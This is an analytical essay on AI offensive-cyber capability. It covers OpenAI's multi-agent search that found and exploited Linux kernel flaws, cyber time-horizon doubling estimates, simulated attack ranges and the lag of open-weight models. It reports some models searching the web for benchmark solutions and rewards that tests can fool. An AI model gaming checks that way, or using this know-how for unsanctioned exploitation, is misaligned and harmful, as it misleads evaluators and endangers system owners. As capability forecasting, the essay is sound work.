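The most detailed public record of a large vulnerability search is OpenAI's, released on 4 November 2026. The search targeted the Linux kernel, the operating system core used by most web servers and every Android phone. It used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had trained further for security work. OpenAI made the model available to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher.

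Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how the run divided the work. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for parts worth examining. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents set up isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) and tried to reproduce each suspected flaw there. Exploit agents then tried to use the reproduced flaws to take full control of the virtual machine while its modern defences were switched on. The system also drafted patches for people to review.

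The final count covers only local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The table shows how many flaws passed each stage. The last column is the total model cost of $1.21 million divided by the number of flaws left at that stage.

| Stage | Flaws | Pass rate from previous stage | Share of all candidates | Model cost per flaw |
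|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | | 100% | $524 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | 74.7% | $702 |
| Exploited | 948 | 55.0% | 41.1% | $1,276 |

About a quarter of the candidates, 584, failed the first check. Some were false alarms, and others may have been real flaws that the triage agents could not trigger. The 74.7% pass rate depends on how selective the analyst agents were. If they had forwarded only their strongest candidates, the rate would have been higher, but the run would probably have found fewer flaws.

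Another 776 flaws could be reproduced but did not lead to an exploit. A better model might exploit some of them, so 948 is a lower limit on the number of exploitable flaws among the 1,724.

Each exploit cost about $1,280, well below the $6,650 per distinct flaw that the seven teams together spent in DARPA's 2025 final, even though that contest did not require exploits. The comparison is rough because DARPA's figure covers seven overlapping searches and OpenAI's excludes human review. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that human researchers checked the findings before sending vulnerabilities and proposed fixes to the maintainers. In the study of DARPA's final, one person needed a week to check Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws. At that pace, one person would need about 18 weeks to check patches for 948 flaws.

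The number of new flaws is also uncertain. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If that discussion began before OpenAI's agents found them, only about 630 were new, and the cost per new exploitable flaw was about $1,900. The run would still have produced by far the largest published set of exploitable flaws in one well-studied program.

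### Stronger models in the same pipeline

OpenAI also ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through the same pipeline. It produced exploits for 166 flaws, while GPT-6 Cyber produced exploits for 948, or 5.7 times as many. OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Because the target and the surrounding software stayed the same, the result is much better evidence for that conclusion than a comparison of two companies' totals.

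The result also counters part of AISLE's argument, because most of the 948 exploits on this target needed the newer model, though a good pipeline may also be necessary. In fuzzing, Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of machines added a roughly constant number of bugs. Changing the model here multiplied the number of exploits, which fits their critic's point that better methods can make hard bugs easy.

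The ratio of 5.7 is unsuitable as a growth rate because the newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had extra security training, while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. On ExploitGym, where OpenAI compared two specialised models, the score rose by a factor of only 1.5. That test starts from a known flaw, whereas the kernel run required the agents to find one first, and small improvements at each stage multiply. If exploitation in the kernel also improved by a factor of 1.5, the number of reproduced flaws would have had to grow by a factor of 3.8 to produce the full ratio. OpenAI's comparison would be more informative if it included the older model's count at each stage and the amount spent on that model's run.

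The table compares the main searches of real software.

| Search | Human role | Check | Count | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | chose which code changes to examine | crash | 1 | none given |
| Big Sleep on various projects, to August 2025 | reviewed reports before sending them | reproduction by the agent | 20 | none given |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | reviewed findings | reproduction, then human review | several dozen | under $20,000 |
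| Mythos Preview on Firefox, 2026 | ran the search, confirmed and fixed flaws | Mozilla's judgement | 271 | none given |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, 2026 | reviewed and fixed flaws | reproducible test, then Mozilla's rating | 81 of high severity | none given |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux, 2026 | reviewed findings before reporting | working exploit | 948 | $1.21 million |

The counts do not form a growth curve because the targets differ and the standard of proof ranges from a single crash to full control of a machine.

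### How quickly maintainers can fix the flaws

OpenAI reported 304 serious flaws to the kernel's maintainers at once, about a third as many as it had exploited. According to OpenAI, the maintainers were moving quickly to patch them. Mozilla also began adding fixes to Firefox soon after receiving OpenAI's reports, according to Bot Mutiny. Both descriptions come from OpenAI and date from the first days after the announcement, when developers were likely making the easiest repairs.

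The kernel's public records give a better idea of its maintainers' capacity. The project releases a new version every nine or ten weeks and gives each fixed vulnerability a CVE, an entry in a worldwide public catalogue. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per release stayed around 500 from version 6.9 to version 6.19, then rose to nearly 2,000 as large numbers of AI-found bugs came in. At that rate, the 304 flaws amount to about 15% of what the developers fix in one release, and all 948 to a little under half.

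These figures are imperfect evidence that the workload is manageable, because the kernel's developers assign CVEs to almost any bug fix that could affect security. Many of the 2,000 are much less serious than a flaw with a working exploit. The total also depends on what others report. TechSpot mentions that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had recently helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities across the kernel and other open-source projects.

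Patches also take time to reach users. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, puts the average time to exploit at 63 days for 2018, 32 for 2020, 5 for 2024 and minus 7 for 2026 in his 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*. The negative figure means that, on average, attackers started using a flaw a week before the fix came out. Most of the fall happened before AI agents could find or exploit flaws in major software, so AI cannot be the main cause. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers had, for the first time, used an AI system to build exploits in real attacks with no human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

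### False reports

The companies' figures describe findings that had passed several checks, but maintainers also receive reports from people who checked nothing. In 2025 the kernel's security team was getting about one report a week that Kroah-Hartman called "AI-hallucinated" (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025), and Kroah-Hartman thought other projects had it worse.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, wrote that more than 15% of reports to its bug bounty had once described real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports, on average, for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in poor reports.

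In the same month, OpenSSL announced 12 vulnerabilities, and AISLE's system had found all of them, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days*. AISLE's staff verified the automatic pipeline's findings by hand before contacting the developers, and OpenSSL's maintainers decided which ones deserved a CVE. AI was therefore producing some of the best and some of the worst reports that open-source projects received, and much of the difference depended on whether anyone had checked the output before sending it. But checking delays reports, so real flaws may sit for months among Carlini's unreported kernel candidates.

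The average quality of reports then improved. Kroah-Hartman noticed that the kernel's security mailbox, once full of AI junk, suddenly began to receive reports with exact line numbers, reproducible exploits and good explanations of the cause. According to besthub.dev, he could think of two explanations: the models had become much better at understanding code, or security researchers had begun a coordinated search of old code.

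Good reports create a different problem, duplication, when many people run similar searches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned that "because you found it with AI, 100 other people also found it with AI". The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that Torvalds therefore stopped treating AI-found bugs as secret. On a private mailing list, people reporting a bug cannot see that someone else has already reported it. A forecaster who added up several companies' totals would count some flaws more than once.

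When The Register asked whether Linux's security problems were getting worse, Kroah-Hartman answered "Maybe?" and called the recent flaws very minor because few systems have untrusted users. The comment came before OpenAI's run, but it applies to local privilege escalation in general. Such a flaw can be very serious on a shared server or as the second step of an attack, although on a laptop with one owner an attacker first needs another way in.

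Google's September 2026 analysis of severity across a wider range of software found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely than others to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network (reported in Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). This result counts against the idea that AI mainly finds trivial bugs, but it need not mean that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws. People who pay for a search tend to choose software that is exposed to the internet, and they report the most serious results first. Either habit would produce the same pattern even if the models found all kinds of flaws equally well.

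AI review could also reduce the number of new flaws. Roman Gushchin, a researcher at Google, built Sashiko, a tool that reviews proposed changes to the kernel. According to besthub.dev, in a test on a thousand real patches it detected 53% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later confirmed. If maintainers use such tools widely, later searches will find fewer recent flaws, so a falling count would not mean that the agents had become worse at finding them.

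### Why the record is biased in both directions

Companies choose their own targets, have good reason to pick software where they expect to find flaws, and rarely publish failed searches. Suppose a company searches ten projects at $10,000 each, finds 20 flaws in one and none in the rest, and writes only about the success. Its published cost is $500 per flaw, but the true cost is $5,000. This can happen without dishonesty, since a company has little to announce when a search finds nothing. Heelan's account is unusual in giving the number of runs in which the model failed or reported something false.

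A first search also finds the backlog of old flaws, which inflates its total. OpenAI found 948 exploitable flaws in the kernel after programmers had been adding code to it for 35 years, so multiplying that total by the number of runs per year would give a forecast that is far too high.

Other omissions cause the record to undercount discoveries, because searchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until its maintainers have fixed it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine fewer than 1%. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, which will let anyone confirm later that it had them in April. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes an automatic workflow that found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely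 used projects that had been fuzzed for years, but it does not name the projects because the disclosures are still in progress.

Unreleased models have a similar effect. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and OpenAI ran GPT-6 Cyber on the kernel before releasing it to anyone. Someone who tests only the models that the public can use will measure an earlier stage of progress. If ability doubles every d months and the tested models are L months behind, the real level is

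2^(L/d)

times the measured one. With a doubling time of six months, a lag of three months means that the best private model is about 1.4 times as capable as the test suggests, and a lag of six months means twice as capable.

These biases do not cancel out, because they affect different quantities. Choosing easy targets and hiding failures make the success rate look too high and the cost too low. Withholding disclosures makes the total number of flaws look too low, and holding back models makes each level of ability seem to arrive later than it did.

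A bias distorts a growth rate mainly if it changes over time. If every published model were always three months behind the best private one, the whole curve would shift by three months and its doubling time would stay the same. But the lag has probably varied, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each made their own decisions about release. The targets have changed as well, from one part of SQLite in 2024 to whole browsers and the Linux kernel in 2026. Anthropic's test on a thousand projects and OpenAI's two runs on the kernel avoid this second problem by keeping the target fixed, although each company chose which comparison to publish.

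## Task length and its doubling time

A time horizon can keep growing for as long as testers have longer tasks to add, whereas scores on a fixed set of tasks stop rising once models can solve nearly all of them. Counts of flaws found in real software are a poor measure of growth because the targets and budgets keep changing. Published doubling times for the time horizon on security tasks range from 4.7 to 9.8 months.

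### From expert times to a growth rate

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results:

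P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance that the agent completes a task, t is the time an expert needs for it, and k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and k is 1, the formula gives it an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. If k were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels.

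Researchers estimate growth by plotting the leading models' horizons against release date and fitting an exponential curve. A doubling time of d months means the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon is also an average across tasks, not its chance of solving each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

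### Estimates for security work

An early estimate comes from *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a software engineer's hobby project, which reports a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Peters combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all, ranging from commands an expert could type in a second to contest problems that took 25 hours. Each model attempted each task once and could use its tools only 15 or 25 times on the contest problems.

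Peters estimated most of the human times, often with an AI model's help. Only 40 tasks, from the Cybench benchmark, had recorded times, each set by the first team to solve the problem in the original contest. Such teams are probably much faster than ordinary professionals, which could help explain why the horizon was only a tenth of METR's for software. But if experts were faster by the same factor on every task, every horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

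The early end of Peters's curve is a bigger weakness. Working back from six minutes, at five months per doubling, gives GPT-2, a model from 2019, a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second. No task in the study was close to that short, so this part of the trend is an extrapolation.

In *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters reports having also worked on a later study by Lyptus Research, a non-profit, so the two studies are not independent. Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-2's horizon in the Lyptus study was 30 seconds, about 900 times the value implied by the earlier trend. A higher starting point makes the curve flatter, which probably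 explains much of the difference between the doubling times of five and 9.8 months. The estimate since 2024 does not depend on GPT-2 and is a better guide to the recent pace.

The best models in the Lyptus study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, both were above both trend lines. Joining this result to Peters's would be misleading. It would imply a doubling every seven weeks, from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.1 hours in February 2026, but most of the increase probably comes from different tasks, human times and budgets.

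The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own tasks, so its results are a more independent check. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Experts timed over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

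In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
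|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

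The three estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, at 4.2 to 5.7 months. They come from different task sets, though all three use METR's method and largely the same companies' models. The drop from eight months to 4.7 between AISI's two estimates is harder to interpret. It came within three months, so a few new models or a later starting date for the curve could explain much of it.

AISI checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This doesn't test for errors in the human times, which matter most if they affect only the long tasks. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 3.2 doublings over 15 months. If the experts' figures were right for short tasks but twice too high for long ones, one of those doublings would come from the error, and the true doubling time would be nearly seven months.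 An error of this size is possible in either direction because AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

### The effect of the token budget

Lyptus also ran GPT-5.3 Codex with a limit of ten million tokens per task instead of two million. The model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a factor of 3.4, or about 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

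Similar gains appear in AISI's simulated company networks, where agents may use up to 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount of progress through the attack, with no plateau. Böhme and Falk found the same logarithmic pattern when they added machines to a fuzzer, but newer AI models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

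A fixed token limit probably makes growth look too slow. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens allows a fair comparison between models, but it cuts off the newest ones while they are still making progress. A limit that rises over time makes growth look too fast. Suppose ability at a fixed budget doubles every 5.7 months and testers also raise the budget fivefold over two years. Better models add 4.2 doublings and the larger budget adds another 1.8. The total is six doublings in 24 months, or one every four months, and a reader who didn't know the budget had grown would attribute all six to better models.

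A forecast therefore needs to specify the budget. Attackers and defenders care about what a model can do with the money they are willing to spend, and that amount may grow. A researcher measuring how fast models improve needs the fixed-budget figure.

### Tests that models have outgrown

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

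Locating the curve requires some failed attempts. With k equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 100 hours would solve a 12-hour task 89% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours would solve it 99% of the time. A few attempts on six tasks can't reliably distinguish these rates, although the horizons differ by more than three doublings, or about 16 months at AISI's February pace. METR has the same problem with its own tasks. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

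Scores on ordinary benchmarks neared the maximum even sooner. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Cybench in single attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 80% on CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, and 76% on the company's own contest problems, up from GPT-5's 40% and 27% in August. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation and recommends tests with active defenders.

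The highest possible score may also be well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the required exploit. If OpenAI used the same tasks and settings, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym would be about three-quarters of the maximum.

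To get around saturation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, giving more weight to tests that still separate the best models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index supports AISI's finding of a jump without relying on estimates of how long tasks take humans, which are a weak point in that finding. But the two share some data, because the index includes AISI's tests.

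Later models also improved sharply on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a test of finding zero-days in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top grade. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the grades are not a reliable scale of difficulty for AI.

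On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, the newer model scored 59% and the older one 27%. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, on the same benchmark. These results show continued progress after AISI's doubling-time estimates, but they can't extend the task-length curve because they are percentages of tasks solved.

### Attacks on simulated networks

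AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In the first published results, it succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI's later report lists three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. With only ten runs each, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling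 Tower before.

Six successes in ten attempts at a 20-hour task are weak evidence that the 50% horizon exceeds 20 hours. The attempts were all at one task, whose length AISI estimated, and the agents had 40 times as many tokens as in the tests behind the 4.7-month figure.

By December 2026, models had also solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 23 of their completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that its chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

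All three models came out between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, so the success rate rose from zero to 100% within a few months. Such a jump is a poor measure of how fast the underlying ability improved, because small gains at each stage multiply, as they may have done in OpenAI's kernel run. An agent that passes each stage of an attack 90% of the time will complete 30 independent stages 4% of the time, but if it passes each stage 99% of the time, it will complete all 30 74% of the time.

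Time and cost still distinguish the two successful models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which is 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much. These are the models' own running times, so they can't be compared with horizons in human hours. AISI could track time and cost on the same range for years after the success rate stops being informative.

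The range was easier than a real company's network because it had no security staff, cloud systems or real users, and because a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. AISI cautions that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network.

### How much of the work is vulnerability research

Most of these tests measure a broader skill than finding vulnerabilities. In Peters's study, 362 of the 552 tasks, about two-thirds, involved writing or completing commands, with no flaw to find or exploit. The other 190 were capture-the-flag problems, which included cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) as well as finding and exploiting flaws. Every task longer than a few minutes was a capture-the-flag problem. Peters planned to add real flaws from CVE-Bench and CyberGym to the follow-up that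 became the Lyptus study, but CyberGym's tasks do not test discovery from scratch.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists vulnerability research and exploitation as one skill, alongside reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, but doesn't give the number of tasks for each. A doubling time from this suite describes security work in general, and vulnerability discovery could be improving faster or more slowly. The paper sorts 70 of its 96 tasks by difficulty. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert.

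Epoch AI found much better evidence of recent progress in exploitation than in discovery. In June 2026 it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview arrived. Spending on searches also rose, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. On curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview reported one real vulnerability, which was minor, and four false ones.

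A time horizon may also be a poor measure of vulnerability discovery because much of that work can be split into shorter tasks and done in parallel. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour work, because a thousand people could do them at once, and it treats searching for needles in a huge haystack the same way. In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, many agents could read different parts of the code in parallel, so adding agents would cover more code even if no single agent could do longer tasks.

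Exploitation is harder to divide up, because each step tends to depend on the result of the last. Discovery is also hard to divide up when a flaw arises from several distant parts of a program. A growing horizon should therefore help most with writing exploits and finding such flaws. The horizon doubled every 4.7 months, but a forecaster would need separate evidence to assume that the number of flaws found would double at the same rate.

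### Comparisons with human experts

Direct comparisons with people are scarcer, but Cybench offers an indirect one because its problems come from contests for skilled human teams. Opus 4.5 scored about 82%, so it could solve most of the problems that the fastest teams had solved, including some that took them hours. But the model may have read about these problems in training, whereas they were new to the teams. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access.

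*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares the time and cost of solving capture-the-flag problems for an AI agent, CAI, and for human participants. It concludes that CAI matched or exceeded human speed but not human strategic reasoning. Strategic reasoning matters when opponents respond to one another's moves, so solving fixed problems quickly is weak evidence of how an agent would do in a contest where teams attack and defend at the same time. Mayhem finished last in such a contest at DEF CON in 2016.

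*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) studies a more realistic task, probing a working environment for weaknesses. It reports that the professionals together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, each finding between three and 13. Two of the tested agents stopped early, Codex within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while a third, ARTEMIS, kept submitting findings for longer.

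The most successful person found only about a quarter of the group's total, because most of the vulnerabilities were each found by just one or two people. An agent could find more than any individual and still find far less than the group. A time horizon can't measure this difference because it compares an agent with one expert at a time.

### The lag of open-weight models

The leading models in these tests are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The time between a closed model and an open one of similar ability indicates how long defenders have before attackers can use that ability without restrictions.

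AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months falls within AISI's newer range.

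With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as the best open model's if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that open models may not reproduce that jump as quickly. The lag also depends on the test. On the shorter tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out.

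AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, but open models are much cheaper to run. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Since extra tokens lengthen the horizon, open models could lag closed ones by less at equal spending.

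## Training models on code that is checked by running it

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time starts with the reasoning models of late 2024. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the key driver behind such models. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A forecaster needs to know what this training can add and whether its gains shrink as developers spend more on it. Most published evidence comes from ordinary programming and mathematics, but some of it also applies to security, where a crash can serve as the check.

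### How test results change a model

Suppose a training exercise is to write a function that sorts name badges by surname. The model writes 16 programs, and software runs each one on several lists and compares the output with the correct order. A program that passes every test receives a reward of 1, and any other program receives 0. For mathematics exercises, software compares the final answer with a stored solution. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can generate millions of them.

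The training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average. If four of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write the passing programs and less likely to write the failing ones, and the updated model attempts the next batch of exercises. In their experiments for *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 512 problems per step with 16 answers each, so a run of 200 steps scored about 1.6 million answers.

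The reward depends only on the test results. A program with a bug that the tests miss gets the same reward as a correct program, and a correct program that fails a badly written test gets no reward.

Developers can also use the same tests without training the model, by having it write 100 programs and keeping one that passes. This can greatly raise the success rate, but the model stays the same, so the next exercise takes another 100 attempts and needs its own tests. A trained model may solve a new exercise on the first attempt, even if nobody has written tests for it.

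### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for a fuzzer's chance of triggering a bug also applies to a model's attempts at an exercise. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. It can therefore solve most such exercises if tests identify a correct attempt.

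When p is 0.1% and k is 64, the chance of at least one success is only about 6%, so about 94% of groups in training contain none. Every reward in those groups is 0, so no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. Researchers call this problem sparse reward. At this value of p, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average.

A very easy exercise is just as useless, because every attempt passes and none does better than the others. The algorithm can learn from a group only if it contains at least one success and one failure. The table gives the chance that a group meets this condition.

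| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

Training therefore works best on exercises of medium difficulty for the model, and which exercises those are changes as it improves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that training eventually reached a higher level of performance when they stopped repeating problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering problems so that they lead up to the ones the model cannot yet solve. With either approach, developers need a continuing supply of harder exercises with reliable tests.

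Average success rates can make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts overall might succeed on 2% of attempts at half the exercises and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at each exercise would then solve 43% of the exercises, instead of the 63% expected if every exercise had a 1% success rate, and no number of attempts would solve more than half.

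### Contest results

OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were among the first prominent models trained this way. Smaller open projects soon applied the method to code. One such project, CodeR1-Zero, trained a model on 12,000 programming exercises. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model solved more test problems on the first attempt than the model it started from.

By September 2025, OpenAI's system had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the top university programming contest, within the students' five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best human team solved 11. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved.

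According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the system that got a perfect score at the ICPC solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models and had not trained any of them specifically for the ICPC, so their skill carried over to problems they had not practised. But the system chose which of its models' answers to submit, so the perfect score reflects selection as well as training. Contest problems also suit models trained on code that is checked by running it, because each one specifies exactly what the program must do and the judges can check the program by running tests.

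### Benchmarks of ordinary software work

Real software work is messier, and attempts to measure it have had problems with their tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. One set of hidden tests checks whether the problem is gone, and another checks whether the rest of the code still works.

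Software engineers later selected 500 of these tasks for a version called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Flaws in the benchmark may explain much of this apparent slowdown. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score around 84%.

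Other errors made the scores too high. All the leading models OpenAI examined could recall details of some tasks or their published fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

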